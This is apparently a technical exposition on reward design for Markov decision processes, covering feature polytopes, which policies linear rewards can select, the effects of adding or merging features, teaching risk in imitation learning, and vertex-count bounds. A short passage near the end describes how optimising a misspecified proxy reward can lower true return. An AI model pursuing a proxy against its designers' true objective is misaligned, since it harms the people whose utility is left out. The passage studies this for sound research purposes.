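If non-trivial weights make a policy optimal, the same weights with a 0 for the new feature still do, so adding a feature cannot make a selectable policy never selectable. For the same reason, any set of policies that was exactly the optimal set for some weights can still be the optimal set.

Adding a feature cannot reduce the number of vertices. Each old vertex has a face of the new polytope above it, and every face has at least one vertex. Faces above different old vertices share no points, so these vertices are all distinct. New vertices can also appear above points that were not vertices.

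Both effects occur in the two-state example. With x alone, only SM and MS are at vertices. Adding y keeps them at vertices and separates SS and MM vertically, so those become vertices too. With y alone, the segment runs from SS at 0 to MM at 2, and SM and MS share the interior point 0.5. Adding x separates SM and MS horizontally, so they also become vertices. Linear rewards on either feature alone can select only two deterministic policies, while rewards on both features can select all four.

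Kaibel (2011), in *Extended Formulations in Combinatorial Optimization*, notes that the total number of faces cannot fall, because each old face corresponds to a different new one. But the number of flat sides can fall. In Kaibel's example, the convex hull of the eight points at +1 and −1 on each axis in four dimensions has 16 flat sides, but it is a projection of a seven-dimensional simplex that has only eight.

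We can read the eight points as options in a single choice. With the original four features, all eight options are already vertices, but only 81 of the 255 non-empty sets of options can be exactly the optimal set. For example, a pair of options at opposite ends of an axis cannot be the optimal set, because the segment between them passes through the centre of the polytope. Adding three suitable features makes all 255 sets possible.

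### How a policy can lose strict selectability

Suppose an agent chooses once among outcomes with features (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). With the first feature alone, the polytope is the segment from 0 to 1, and the last three outcomes share the vertex at 1. All four outcomes are then strictly selectable, because ties are allowed between policies with the same feature totals.

Adding the second feature turns the segment into a triangle. The vertex at 1 becomes the edge from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the outcome at its midpoint, (1, 0.5), is now selectable only in a tie. So the number of vertices rises from two to three, but the number of strictly selectable outcomes falls from four to three.

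The designer has lost no control. The weights (1, 0) make the last three outcomes optimal, just as a positive weight on the first feature did before. The second feature distinguishes between these outcomes, but a positive weight on it favours the outcome with features (1, 1) and a negative weight favours the one with features (1, 0).

A third feature can make the middle outcome strictly selectable again. If the feature is 1 for that outcome and 0 for the others, the four outcomes become the corners of a tetrahedron. Strict selectability can therefore disappear and return as the designer adds features.

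Adding a feature can permanently remove a randomised policy from a vertex. If the only feature is the number of moves out of state 1, the policy that stays in state 1 and flips a coin in state 2 shares a vertex with SS and SM. After the designer adds y, the coin-flipping policy has height 1/3, between SS at 0 and SM at 0.5, so it lies inside an edge. No further feature of states and actions can return it to a vertex, because the two features already determine the whole occupancy measure.

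An outcome can lose Pareto optimality in the same way. With only the first feature, the three outcomes at 1 are all Pareto-optimal, but once the second is added, (1, 1) dominates the other two. Malinowska and Torres (2007) show in *A Computational Approach to Essential and Nonessential Objective Functions* that if no two Pareto-optimal outcomes have the same totals on the old features, they all remain Pareto-optimal after the addition. That condition fails here because the three outcomes have the same total on the first feature.

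### Features that add nothing

A new feature is redundant if it is a combination of the existing features and a shaping term (a reward whose total is the same under every policy):

φ_new(s, a) = c₁φ₁(s, a) + … + cₖφₖ(s, a) + Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)].

If the new feature's total is c₁μ₁ + … + cₖμₖ plus a constant, the new polytope is a tilted copy of the old one, with a single point above each old point. Putting a weight v on the new feature has the same effect as adding vcᵢ to each old weight wᵢ, so the designer gains no new ranking of policies.

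Every feature that is not redundant makes at least one more policy selectable, provided that every state is reachable. The proof uses the length of the interval of new-feature totals above each point of the old polytope. Mixing two policies mixes their totals, so the length above a mixture of two points is at least the same mixture of the lengths above them. If the length is zero at one point in the relative interior, it must therefore be zero everywhere. Then the old totals determine the new one as a linear function plus a constant. Subtracting the matching combination of old features leaves a reward whose total is the same for all policies. Such a reward must be a shaping term, so the new feature is redundant.

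If the new feature is not redundant, the interval above every relative-interior point has positive length. A policy at the top of such an interval was not selectable before, but it now lies on a proper face and so is selectable. Such a policy need not be deterministic, as the example with eight options shows.

In the two-state example, consider the number of moves out of state 1 as a third feature. It equals

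½ × (moves) − ½ × (presence in state 1) + the shaping term for Ψ = (1, 0).

This gives ½ − ½ + 1 = 1 for the pair (1, move) and ½ − 0 − ½ = 0 for (2, move). Both "stay" pairs also give 0. With weights (1, 0, 2) on the three features, the policies SS, SM, MS and MM earn 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Each return is exactly 1 more than under the weights (0, 1) on x and y, so the third feature doesn't change which policies are selected.

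In a larger problem, the designer can test for redundancy without computing any policies. The definition gives one linear equation for each state-action pair. The unknowns are the k coefficients cᵢ and the |S| values of Ψ. The feature is redundant exactly when the equations have a solution.

The test assumes that weights may have either sign. If the weights must be non-negative, a redundant feature can still change what the designer can select. Malinowska and Torres call an objective nonessential if removing it leaves the Pareto-optimal set unchanged. An objective that is a combination of the others with non-negative coefficients is always nonessential, a result they take from Gal and Leberling.

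One example from the literature has two coordinates, p and q, and includes the objectives f = p + 3q and g = 3p. The objective 2p + q is nonessential because it equals f/3 + 5g/9, a combination of f and g with nonnegative coefficients. The objective −3p − q equals −f/3 − 8g/9, so it does not meet this condition. If p and q range independently from 0 to 1, adding −3p − q expands the set of Pareto-optimal points from (1, 1) alone to every point. If the only available points are on the segment p + q = 1, every point is Pareto-optimal with or without it. Whether an objective is essential therefore depends on the available points as well as on its formula.

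Löhne and Zillmann (2025), in *Low-Rank Multi-Objective Linear Programming*, keep only as many objectives as are linearly independent and change the rule for comparing outcomes so that the Pareto-optimal set stays the same. Changing the rule amounts to changing which weights the designer may use. For example, non-negative weights on x, y and the number of stays (2 − y) allow the same selections as a non-negative weight on x and a weight of either sign on y. Adding the number of stays as a feature leaves the shape of the polytope unchanged but makes SS selectable.

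### The saturation point

Each non-redundant feature adds one dimension to the feature polytope. The feature polytope is the image of the occupancy polytope, so it has at most |S|(|A|−1) dimensions. A list can therefore contain at most |S|(|A|−1) non-redundant features of states and actions. With ten states and four actions the limit is 30, and in the two-state example it is 2. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same bound from the shaping rewards that have a return of 0 under every policy.

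A designer can reach the limit by leaving out one action in each state and using an indicator for every other state-action pair. The flow equations then determine the missing entries. In the two-state example, leaving out "stay" gives two features, the moves out of state 1 and the moves out of state 2, which select the same policies as x and y. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same method for problems with N steps, where a separate set of entries for each step gives N|S|(|A|−1) coordinates.

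At saturation, the feature polytope is the occupancy polytope in other coordinates, so every deterministic policy is strictly selectable. Some policies may still share a vertex, as SS and SM do when the agent always starts in state 1, and no added feature can separate them.

### From one score to whole histories

The saturation point depends on what the features can record. The table gives the maximum number of useful features in the two-state example.

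| What the features can depend on | Most useful features |
|---|---|
| One fixed aggregate score | 1 |
| Current state | 1 |
| State and action | 2 |
| State, action and previous action | 6 |
| State, action and time, over ten decisions | 20 |
| Whole history, over ten decisions | 2,046 |

With a single aggregate score, the designer can choose only whether to maximise or minimise it. If the score is x + y, SS and MS score 1, SM scores 2 and MM scores 3. A positive weight selects MM, a negative weight makes SS and MS tie for best, and no weight selects SM.

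At most |S| − 1 state features are useful, because the discounted times in all the states have a fixed sum. With ten states and four actions, the limit is 9, compared with 30 for features that can also depend on the action. The two-state example has only one useful state feature, so a linear reward on state features still cannot make SS or MM uniquely optimal.

If features can already depend on the state and action, letting them also depend on the next state adds nothing in a fixed environment, because we can replace such a feature with its average over next states, which depends only on the current state and action. That average may change if the transition probabilities change, so dependence on the next state can matter when a designer reuses a reward in another environment. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) let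 the reward depend on the next state and find structure that earlier analyses of state-action rewards missed.

Some tasks depend on more than the current step. Abel and colleagues give the example of safely reaching a goal in under thirty steps, or at least a subgoal in under twenty. A feature of the current state and action cannot represent such deadlines unless the state includes the time. The usual solution is to add whatever the feature depends on to the state.

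Adding memory to the state also produces a new polytope that projects onto the old one. Summing the entries that differ only in what the agent remembers gives an ordinary occupancy measure, because memory adds no points to the original polytope. If every policy visits every original state, exactly one point of the new polytope projects onto each original vertex, because an agent that matches a deterministic policy's occupancy measure must always take that policy's action, whatever it remembers. All deterministic policies therefore remain strictly selectable if the designer can reward every pair of enlarged state and action.

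For example, suppose the state also records the previous action, and let z be the discounted number of times the agent switches between staying and moving. SS and MM never switch, so z = 0 for both. SM switches at the second step if it starts in state 2, so its average z is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, and MS has the same average. If the agent flips a coin once and then follows SS or MM forever, z is still 0. If it flips a coin at every step, z = 0.5. These last two agents have the same ordinary occupancy measure, with feature totals (1, 1), but different values of z. Agents with feature totals (1, 1) can have any value of z from 0 to 1.

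A weight of −1 on z and 0 on the other features makes SS and MM optimal and SM and MS suboptimal. No ordinary reward can do this, because SS and MM are at opposite corners of the kite. However, an agent with memory can also avoid switching with two other deterministic policies: it can stay forever if it starts in state 1 and move forever if it starts in state 2, or do the reverse. The four policies have (x, y) totals (1, 0), (4/3, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 1), which are the corners of a rhombus. SS and MM are at opposite corners of this rhombus, so they still cannot be the only optimal policies. The designer can require each run to use a single action, but cannot make the action used from one starting state depend on the action used from the other.

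*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats Abel and colleagues' XOR task as a preference over sequences of states and actions and reports that a simple way of constructing the state resolves the counterexample.

Longer memories raise the limit quickly. With ten decisions in the two-state example, the agent must choose an action at 2,046 histories, and each adds one dimension. Without a time limit, there is no saturation point. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an infinite sequence of probability distributions, one for each length of initial segment, to describe the histories that a policy produces.

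## What removing or merging features does

Designers also shorten their lists of features. They may drop a feature that is expensive to measure, or add two features together so that they have only one weight to set. Either change applies a linear map that replaces a policy's feature expectations μ with Aμ, where the matrix A has one row for each feature on the shorter list. In the two-state example, A = (1 0) removes y, the discounted number of moves, and A = (1 1) merges x and y into x + y.

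The kernel of A consists of the vectors v with Av = 0. If the feature expectations of two policies differ by a vector in the kernel, the policies have the same reduced totals, and no weights on the reduced features can rank one above the other. For A = (1 0), which removes y, the kernel is the vertical direction. The feature expectations of SS and MM lie on the same vertical line, so the two policies have the same reduced total.

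### Which policies can still be optimal

With weights u on the shorter list, a policy's return is

u·(Aμ) = (Aᵀu)·μ,

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. So every reward on the shorter list equals a reward on the original list with weights Aᵀu. The vectors of this form are exactly those orthogonal to the kernel. A policy is therefore optimal for some informative reward on the shorter list if and only if its original normal cone contains a non-trivial vector orthogonal to the kernel of A.

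Weis (2010), in *A Note on Touching Cones and Faces*, proves the matching formula for orthogonal projections of any convex set. The normal cone of a projected point is the part of the original cone that lies in the remaining subspace, plus every vector perpendicular to that subspace. The perpendicular vectors contribute only trivial weights, because the projected set has no extent in their direction.

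Removing a feature fixes its weight at 0, while merging two features into their sum forces their weights to be equal. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, a designer who merges the two off-road positions can no longer penalise driving off one side of the road more than the other. Removing just one of the five road positions doesn't change which policies a linear reward can make optimal, because the other four determine its value.

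Removing y from the two-state example leaves only SM and MS selectable, because the cones of SS and MM contain no non-trivial weights of the form (w₁, 0).

A designer can also merge the two features in other proportions, which gives a score x + cy. The only choice left is whether to maximise or minimise the score, so usually just two of the four deterministic policies remain:

| Value of c | Highest score | Lowest score |
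|---|---|---|
| c < −1 | SS | MM |
| −1 < c < −1/3 | SM | MM |
| −1/3 < c < 1/3 | SM | MS |
| 1/3 < c < 1 | MM | MS |
| c > 1 | MM | SS |

Removing y is the same as setting c = 0. At the four values of c between the rows, every point on one side of the kite has the same score, so the policies at the two ends of that side tie. For example, SS and MS tie when c = 1.

Ziegler, in *Projected Products of Polygons*, calls a face strictly preserved if its image is a face, no two of its points have the same image, and no point outside it maps into that image. With c = 1, MM is strictly preserved. SS maps to an end of the segment, but so does MS, and SM maps to the interior. *Topological obstructions for vertex numbers of Minkowski sums* shows the same three outcomes for the vertices of a pentagon projected onto a line. Two vertices cannot share an image vertex if the direction of projection is in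 general position with respect to the edges. In that case, according to the lectures *Convex Polytopes*, a vertex maps to a vertex if and only if it has a normal vector orthogonal to the direction of projection.

Shortening the feature list reverses the effects of adding a feature. A never-selectable policy stays never selectable, but a policy that was selectable only in a tie can become strictly selectable if the policies it tied with now have the same feature totals as it does.

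If a shorter feature list gives the same totals to two policies that used to have different ones, at least one policy that was selectable no longer is. This is because recovering the original list would require adding at least one non-redundant feature, and each such feature makes at least one more policy selectable, as shown earlier.

### A learner who lacks some features

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla study the same map in imitation learning. A teacher knows the environment and the true reward weights w*, scaled to length 1. The learner observes the features Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), and they call A the learner's "worldview". The learner watches the teacher's demonstrations and looks for a policy whose reduced feature expectations match the teacher's.

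Haug and colleagues describe a corridor of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. A learner who can recognise only the middle cell may copy the mirror image of the optimal policy. They point out that it is safer to demonstrate a worse policy, which goes to the middle cell and then alternates between that cell and the one to its right. The learner may still copy the mirror image, but it then loses less reward. If γ = 0.5 and the rewards equal the numbers above, the optimal policy earns 0.48 and its mirror image −0.48, while the safer policy earns 0.17 and its mirror image −0.17.

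The two-state example is similar. Suppose the true weights are proportional to (1, 0.5), so that MM is optimal with an unscaled return of 2, and the learner observes only x. If the teacher demonstrates MM, the learner may copy SS instead and earn 1. If the teacher demonstrates SM, the learner must copy it exactly and earns 1.75, because no other point of the kite has x = 1.5.

To measure the danger, Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk

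ρ(A; w*) = the largest value of w*·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. This is the length of the projection of w* onto the kernel. The risk is 0 if w* is orthogonal to the kernel, and 1 if w* lies in it. In the corridor the risk is 1, because the only cell the learner can recognise has a true weight of 0.

If the learner matches the teacher's reduced feature expectations exactly, the difference between their full feature expectations lies in the kernel. The gap between their true returns is then at most ρ times the length of that difference, and so at most ρ times the diameter of the feature polytope (the largest distance between two of its points). If the learner only comes within ε of a match, Haug and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives

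gap < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) × diameter,

where σ(A) is the smallest length of Av over unit vectors v orthogonal to the kernel. The proof splits the difference into a part in the kernel and a part orthogonal to it. The kernel part is no longer than the diameter, so it contributes at most ρ times the diameter. The orthogonal part has length less than ε/σ(A), and since w* has length 1, it contributes less than that.

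The reward gap can equal the bound. Scaling (1, 0.5) to length 1 gives w* ≈ (0.894, 0.447), so removing y creates a risk of 0.447. The diameter of the kite is 2, the distance from SS to MM, so the bound for an exact match is 0.447 × 2 = 0.894. Under w*, MM earns 1.789 and SS earns 0.894, a gap of 0.894. The gap reaches the bound because SS and MM are a full diameter apart and differ only in y, the feature that the learner lacks.

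### Smooth boundaries and corners

Proposition 1 of Haug and colleagues gives a second interpretation of the teaching risk. If the risk is positive, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal for every reward the learner can consider. The zero reward has to be an exception. They assume that the set of feature expectations is the closure of a bounded open set with a smooth boundary, and remark that only the proofs need this. But their environments have finitely many states and actions, so the set is a polytope, which has corners if it has two or more dimensions.

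In the two-state example with true weights (1, 0.5), MM is optimal and the risk is 0.447. Removing y makes MM never selectable, so the proposition's conclusion holds. With true weights (1, 0.2), the returns of SS, SM, MS and MM are 1, 1.6, 0.6 and 1.4, so SM is optimal. After scaling the weights to unit length, the risk is 0.2/√1.04, or about 0.20. The conclusion fails in this case because, after y is removed, SM is still the only optimum for a learner who puts a positive weight on x.

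The number of moves is a feature of actions, but Haug and colleagues define features only on states. Their own corridor provides a counterexample that fits their definition. If the learner can recognise only the right-hand cell, the kernel contains every vector that is zero for that cell, and the risk is √0.6, or about 0.77. But the truly optimal policy reaches that cell as quickly as possible and returns to it at every second step, so it is the only optimal policy for a positive weight on the learner's feature.

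The proof fails at corners. On a smooth boundary, each point has only one outward normal direction. If w* is the normal at the optimal point and is not orthogonal to the kernel, some kernel vector leads from that point into the interior of the set. The point therefore maps to the interior of the projected set and cannot be optimal there. At the corner SM, the outward normals form a wedge from (1, −1) to (3, 1). The vertical line through SM meets the kite only there, so no vertical step from SM leads inside.

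In a finite MDP, a truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every informative reward on the learner's features if and only if every non-trivial vector in the policy's normal cone has positive teaching risk. Testing the true weights w* alone is not enough, because they are only one vector in that cone. For SM, (1, 0.2) has positive risk but (1, 0) has none. On a smooth boundary, the cone is a single ray, so testing w* is enough.

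The performance bound does not depend on smoothness, but at a corner it can be much larger than the actual loss. With true weights (1, 0.2), it allows a gap of about 0.39 between SM and a policy that matches its x, but SM is the only policy with that x, so the actual gap is zero. A learner whose x is within ε of SM's 1.5 loses at most 1.2ε in unscaled return, because the kite narrows to a point there.

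Theorem 2 of the same paper also survives without the smooth boundary. It says that the learner has some reward, with a weight vector of length 1, under which the truly optimal policy falls short of the best by at most

diameter × ‖A‖ × ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector, and ρ is less than 1. To find such a reward, remove the part of w* that lies in the kernel and rescale the resulting weights on the learner's features. For MM and true weights (1, 0.5), this leaves a weight of 1 on x. The theorem allows a shortfall of 1, and the actual shortfall is 0.5, since x is 1.5 for SM and 1 for MM.

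### Choosing which feature to teach

Since demonstrations alone may not be enough, Haug and colleagues let the teacher add features to the learner's list. For a robot this could mean installing a sensor, and for a person it could mean pointing out something that matters. They assume the teacher must choose from a fixed, finite set of features. Otherwise, the teacher could bring the teaching risk to zero in one step by adding the true reward itself. In each round of their algorithm, TRGREEDY, the teacher adds the feature that lowers the teaching risk most, and the learner then trains a policy to match the demonstrations on all the features it now has.

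The experiments used square grids, with features that record which block of neighbouring cells the agent occupies. The learner used a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. One experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 100 features and random true weights. For every length of the learner's feature list from 1 to 100, the researchers drew five random matrices A and compared the teaching risk with the learner's true performance, measured on a scale from the worst possible policy to the best. Performance varied less when the risk was lower, but it was often high even at fairly large risks, so the bound in Theorem 1 was usually too pessimistic. Weaker discounting also improved performance, because a learner who can find only a distant reward then loses little by travelling to it.

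High risks are hard to avoid with random features. If the matrices favour no direction, the average squared risk with ℓ of 100 features is 1 − ℓ/100, so a learner with 75 features still has a risk of about 0.5.

In 100 runs on a 10 × 10 grid with 25 features, the learner began with five random combinations of those features. A few blocks had high rewards and a few were obstacles with large penalties. TRGREEDY usually began by teaching the learner to recognise one of these blocks. In another 100 runs on 20 × 20 grids, with 70 random teachable features and γ = 0.9, TRGREEDY did clearly better than choosing features at random and slightly worse than PERFGREEDY. PERFGREEDY simulates the learner's training with each candidate feature and picks the one with the best result, but it took much longer to run and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

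Teaching the feature that leaves the lowest risk is not always best, though. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0.5) and the learner starts with no features. Teaching x leaves a risk of 0.447 and teaching y leaves 0.894, so TRGREEDY teaches x, the feature with the larger true weight. The learner then tries to match MM's value of x and may end up with SS. Teaching y first would have been better, because the learner would have had to match y = 2, which only MM achieves.

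A teacher who knows the environment can avoid this mistake by computing the worst case exactly. A linear program finds the occupancy measure with the lowest true return among all those whose reduced feature expectations match the demonstration's. In the example, the worst-case loss in unscaled return is 1 if the learner has x and 0 if the learner has y.

The teaching risk can also be high when the missing feature is redundant. Suppose the features are the times spent in the two states, the true reward counts only time in state 2, and the learner observes only time in state 1. The risk is 1, the highest possible value. But the two times always sum to 2, so a weight of −1 on the learner's feature ranks all policies correctly. We can correct for this by considering only kernel vectors parallel to the feature polytope, since the feature expectations of two policies never differ in any other direction.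 The correction also matters for the grid experiments, because the agent is always in exactly one block, so the block totals have a fixed sum.

The risk also depends on the units. If the designer counts moves in tens, the true weights (1, 0.5) become (1, 5), and the risk of removing the second feature rises from 0.447 to 0.98. The same policies are still selectable, but the performance bound is now five times the actual gap between MM and SS.

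A NIPS 2018 reviewer of Haug and colleagues' paper asked how anyone could compute the risk in practice, since people usually use inverse reinforcement learning when w* is unknown. In the paper's setting the teacher knows w*, so the risk can guide a teacher but not a learner working alone. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) considers learners who have their own preferences and constraints, such as behavioural biases or physical limits, and so do not simply match the demonstrations. It reports that teachers who account for these get significantly better results than teachers who ignore them.

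### Optimising the shorter list

An agent that optimises a reward on the remaining features can do better or worse than one that imitates. With true weights (1, 0.5) and y removed, an agent that maximises x follows SM and earns an unscaled return of 1.75, compared with 2 for MM. An imitator of MM may earn as little as 1. But if the designer gets the sign wrong, the agent minimises x, follows MS and earns only 0.75.

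Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with limited resources in which a person cares about L attributes and the agent's reward covers fewer than L of them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, they give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. In a fixed finite MDP with discounting, the feature polytope is bounded, so the loss is bounded too. If the true weights have length 1, no policy's true return can fall short of the best by more than the polytope's diameter.

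The true return can still fall during optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues explain this with the angle between the true reward and the proxy, the reward the agent optimises. Suppose an optimiser starts at (1, 1), the coin-flipping policy, and increases x as directly as it can. It moves right until it reaches the side between SM and MM at (4/3, 1), then slides down that side to SM. Under true weights (1, 0.5), the return rises from 1.5 to 1.83 and then falls to 1.75. Under (1, 0.2), the return keeps rising, from 1.2 to 1.53 to 1.6.

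The difference comes from the direction of the side, whose outward normal, (3, 1), makes an angle of about 18° with the proxy direction (1, 0). The true weights (1, 0.5) make a larger angle with the proxy, about 27°, so moving down the side lowers the true return. For (1, 0.2) the angle is only about 11°, so the same move raises it. The teaching risk is the sine of the angle between the true weights and the proxy, which is 0.447 in the first case and about 0.20 in the second. Whether the return falls depends not only on this risk but also on which sides of the polytope the optimiser meets.

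## How many policies a given number of features can select

### Policies, totals and vertices

An MDP can have more deterministic policies than distinct feature totals, and more distinct feature totals than vertices of its feature polytope. The vertices are the only feature totals that are uniquely optimal for some choice of weights.

| Example | Deterministic policies | Distinct totals | Vertices |
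|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state example, both features | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, always starting in state 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-state example, only x | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Yang's one-feature problem, m = 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2 |

With one feature, the polytope has at most two vertices, even in Yang's example from earlier, where all 1,024 policies have different totals. With two or more features, the number of vertices depends on how the agent's choices interact.

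### Independent choices

Suppose the agent starts in one of n states with equal probability, takes one of two actions, and the process ends. Let gᵢ be the feature vector of the second action in state i minus that of the first, divided by n. If a policy takes the second action in a set S of states, its feature expectations are a constant plus the sum of gᵢ over S. The feature polytope is therefore a zonotope, a sum of n segments, one for each state.

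Under weights w, the second action is better in state i when w·gᵢ > 0, whatever the agent does elsewhere. A policy is at a vertex exactly when some w makes w·gᵢ positive for every state in S and negative for every other state. *Sizing the White Whale* (2022) tests this with a linear program that requires w·gᵢ ≥ 1 for the states in S and w·gᵢ ≤ −1 for the others. Counting the vertices is therefore the same as counting the ways a hyperplane through the origin can separate n vectors into two groups, which Thomas Cover did in 1965.

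To find the number, note that each state has a hyperplane of weights, w·gᵢ = 0, where its two actions tie. Let R(n, k) be the number of regions into which n of these hyperplanes divide a k-dimensional weight space. The nth hyperplane cuts some of the existing regions in two. It cuts as many as there are regions inside the new hyperplane itself, which has k − 1 dimensions and which the other n − 1 hyperplanes divide. So

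R(n, k) = R(n − 1, k) + R(n − 1, k − 1),

with R(1, k) = R(n, 1) = 2. The solution is

R(n, k) = 2 [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, k−1)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. *Convex Combinatorial Optimization* gives this as an upper bound for any zonotope and remarks that people have rediscovered it many times.

For n = 10 there are 1,024 deterministic policies. The last column counts those that remain selectable if one of the weights must be positive. These counts come from a formula for the upper side of a zonotope in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Here the formula becomes C(n, 0) + … + C(n, k−1).

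| Features | Vertices | Vertices with one weight positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 92 | 56 |
| 4 | 260 | 176 |
| 5 | 512 | 386 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 |

With five features, half the number of choices, linear rewards can select exactly half of the policies. If the number of features k stays fixed while the number of states n grows, the number of vertices grows only like n^(k−1), while the number of policies doubles with every new state. With 100 states and five features, about 7.9 million of the roughly 10³⁰ policies are at vertices.

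The count is exact if the vectors are in general position, meaning that any k of them are linearly independent. Requiring only that no vector is zero and no two are parallel is enough with two features but not with three, contrary to the claim in *A randomized algorithm for enumerating zonotope vertices* (2016). For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) meet this weaker condition, but the first three lie in one plane. The zonotope of all four is a hexagonal prism with 12 vertices, while the formula gives 14.

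### Choices that affect each other

The kite in the two-state example is not a zonotope. When the agent switches from staying to moving in state 1, the totals change by (−0.5, 0.5) if it chooses to stay when in state 2, and by (−0.5, 1.5) if it chooses to move when in state 2. If the effect of the choice in state 1 did not depend on the choice in state 2, the two changes would be equal and the shape would be a parallelogram.

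With two features, the best option in an independent binary choice changes only twice as the weight vector rotates through a full circle, so n such choices give at most 2n vertices. The best option can change more often when a choice leads to other choices. Suppose the agent starts at random in one of three states. In state 1 it collects nothing and moves to state 2 or state 3. In state 2 it collects either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and in state 3 either (0, 1) or (0, −1). The process ends after either of these states.

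The best choice in state 2 depends on the sign of w₁, and the best choice in state 3 depends on the sign of w₂. In state 1 the agent should go to state 2 when |w₁| > |w₂| and to state 3 when |w₁| < |w₂|, so this choice switches four times as w makes a full turn around the origin. The polytope is an octagon, and all eight deterministic policies are at vertices. If the three choices were independent, the polytope would be a hexagon at most.

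### Shortest paths

How large the count can get is well studied when actions have deterministic outcomes, where the problem is to find the best path through a graph. Suppose each edge e costs aₑλ + bₑ, where λ can vary. A path with totals A and B costs Aλ + B, so finding the shortest path means maximising a linear reward with weights (−λ, −1) on two features. As λ varies, the lowest cost is a piecewise-linear function, and each piece corresponds to a vertex of the feature polytope.

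Carstensen proved in 1983 that some graphs with n nodes have at least n^(c log n) pieces, for a constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. Nikolova conjectured in 2009 that planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, have only polynomially many pieces. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan refuted this in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (2018). They replaced each edge of an earlier construction with a path and distributed the edge's cost so that any unintended route through the crossings has too high a cost to be part of a shortest path.

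Carstensen credited Gusfield with a nearly matching upper bound of n^(log n + O(1)). The idea is easiest to see in a graph with an odd number of layers between the start and the end, each with n nodes. Every path passes through one node of the middle layer. For a fixed middle node, the polygon of achievable totals is the sum of a polygon for the first half of the route and one for the second half. The sum of two polygons has at most as many vertices as the two have together. Since there are n possible middle nodes, the polygon for the whole graph has at most 2n times as many vertices as the largest polygon for a half. With 10 nodes in each of 7 layers, there are 10 million paths, but the polygon has at most ½ × 20³ = 4,000 vertices.

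With three features, the sum of two polytopes can have many more vertices than the two combined. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan still obtain an upper bound of n^((log n)² + O(log n)), but their method fails for four or more features. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) describes the number of solutions with one varying parameter as potentially exponential. This is too strong, since the survey also reports Gusfield's bound.

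The lower bound also holds for MDPs. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) converts Carstensen's graphs into MDPs with two goals, reaching a red state and reaching a blue one. At each step the agent continues along the path with probability ½, so it reaches layer i with probability 1/2ⁱ. The chance of jumping to the red or blue state from layer i includes a factor of 2ⁱ, which cancels the 1/2ⁱ. The total probability of reaching red is then a constant minus a multiple of the path's first cost, and the probability of reaching blue depends on the second cost in the same way. The vertices of the Pareto front therefore match those of the shortest-path problem.

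The same construction works with a discount factor γ if we multiply the features of every edge leaving layer i by 1/γⁱ, because the discounted totals then equal the original path totals. So even with two features, the feature-expectation polytope of a discounted MDP can have more than polynomially many vertices, for any fixed γ > 0.

### Two features can select every policy

With random transitions, the number of policies that linear rewards can select can be exponential in the number of choices. The following process has n binary choices and two features, and all 2ⁿ deterministic policies are at vertices of the feature-expectation polytope.

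Each level j has two states, Aⱼ and Bⱼ. The process ends after level 0, where the agent collects (1, 0) in A₀ and nothing in B₀. For j ≥ 1, the agent collects nothing in Aⱼ and chooses whether to move to Aⱼ₋₁ or Bⱼ₋₁. In Bⱼ, it collects (0, 4⁻ʲ) and moves to one of those two states with equal probability.

Ignore discounting for now, and let the weights be (λ, 1). Let Dⱼ be the highest return from Aⱼ minus the highest return from Bⱼ. The larger of two numbers exceeds their average by half the difference between them, so D₀ = λ and

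Dⱼ = ½|Dⱼ₋₁| − 4⁻ʲ.

In state Aⱼ the agent should go to Aⱼ₋₁ if Dⱼ₋₁ is positive and to Bⱼ₋₁ if it is negative. As λ increases from −1 to 1, D₀ changes sign once, at 0. D₁ changes sign at ±½, and D₂ at ±¼ and ±¾. Each Dⱼ changes sign exactly once inside each interval where the signs of the earlier differences are constant. So every combination of signs occurs, and each of the 2ⁿ policies is optimal on its own interval of λ. If the agent has a positive probability of starting in each state, each policy is also uniquely optimal on that interval. With discounting, the same argument works if (γ/4)ʲ replaces 4⁻ʲ.

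For ten choices this gives 1,024 vertices, compared with 20 for ten independent choices and two features. It also fits an older result by Murty, reported in *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010), that the optimal solution of a general linear program can change exponentially many times as one parameter varies.

Many of these vertices make little difference to the return, however. A wrong choice in Aⱼ lowers the return by at most 4^(−(j−1)). A designer with ten choices could fix those at levels 6 to 10 arbitrarily and store only the 32 policies that differ in the first five. For any λ between −1 and 1, the best of these policies has a return less than 0.0014 below the optimum.

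### Counts in random problems

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, counted the policies that were optimal for at least one reward in randomly generated discounted MDPs. Each reward parameter could vary only within an interval, so their counts can miss policies that need more extreme weights. The rewards depended on a few attributes of the state, with two parameters for each attribute. With 64 states and 20 problems of each kind, the averages were:

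| Reward parameters | Average number of policies | Average time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1 second |
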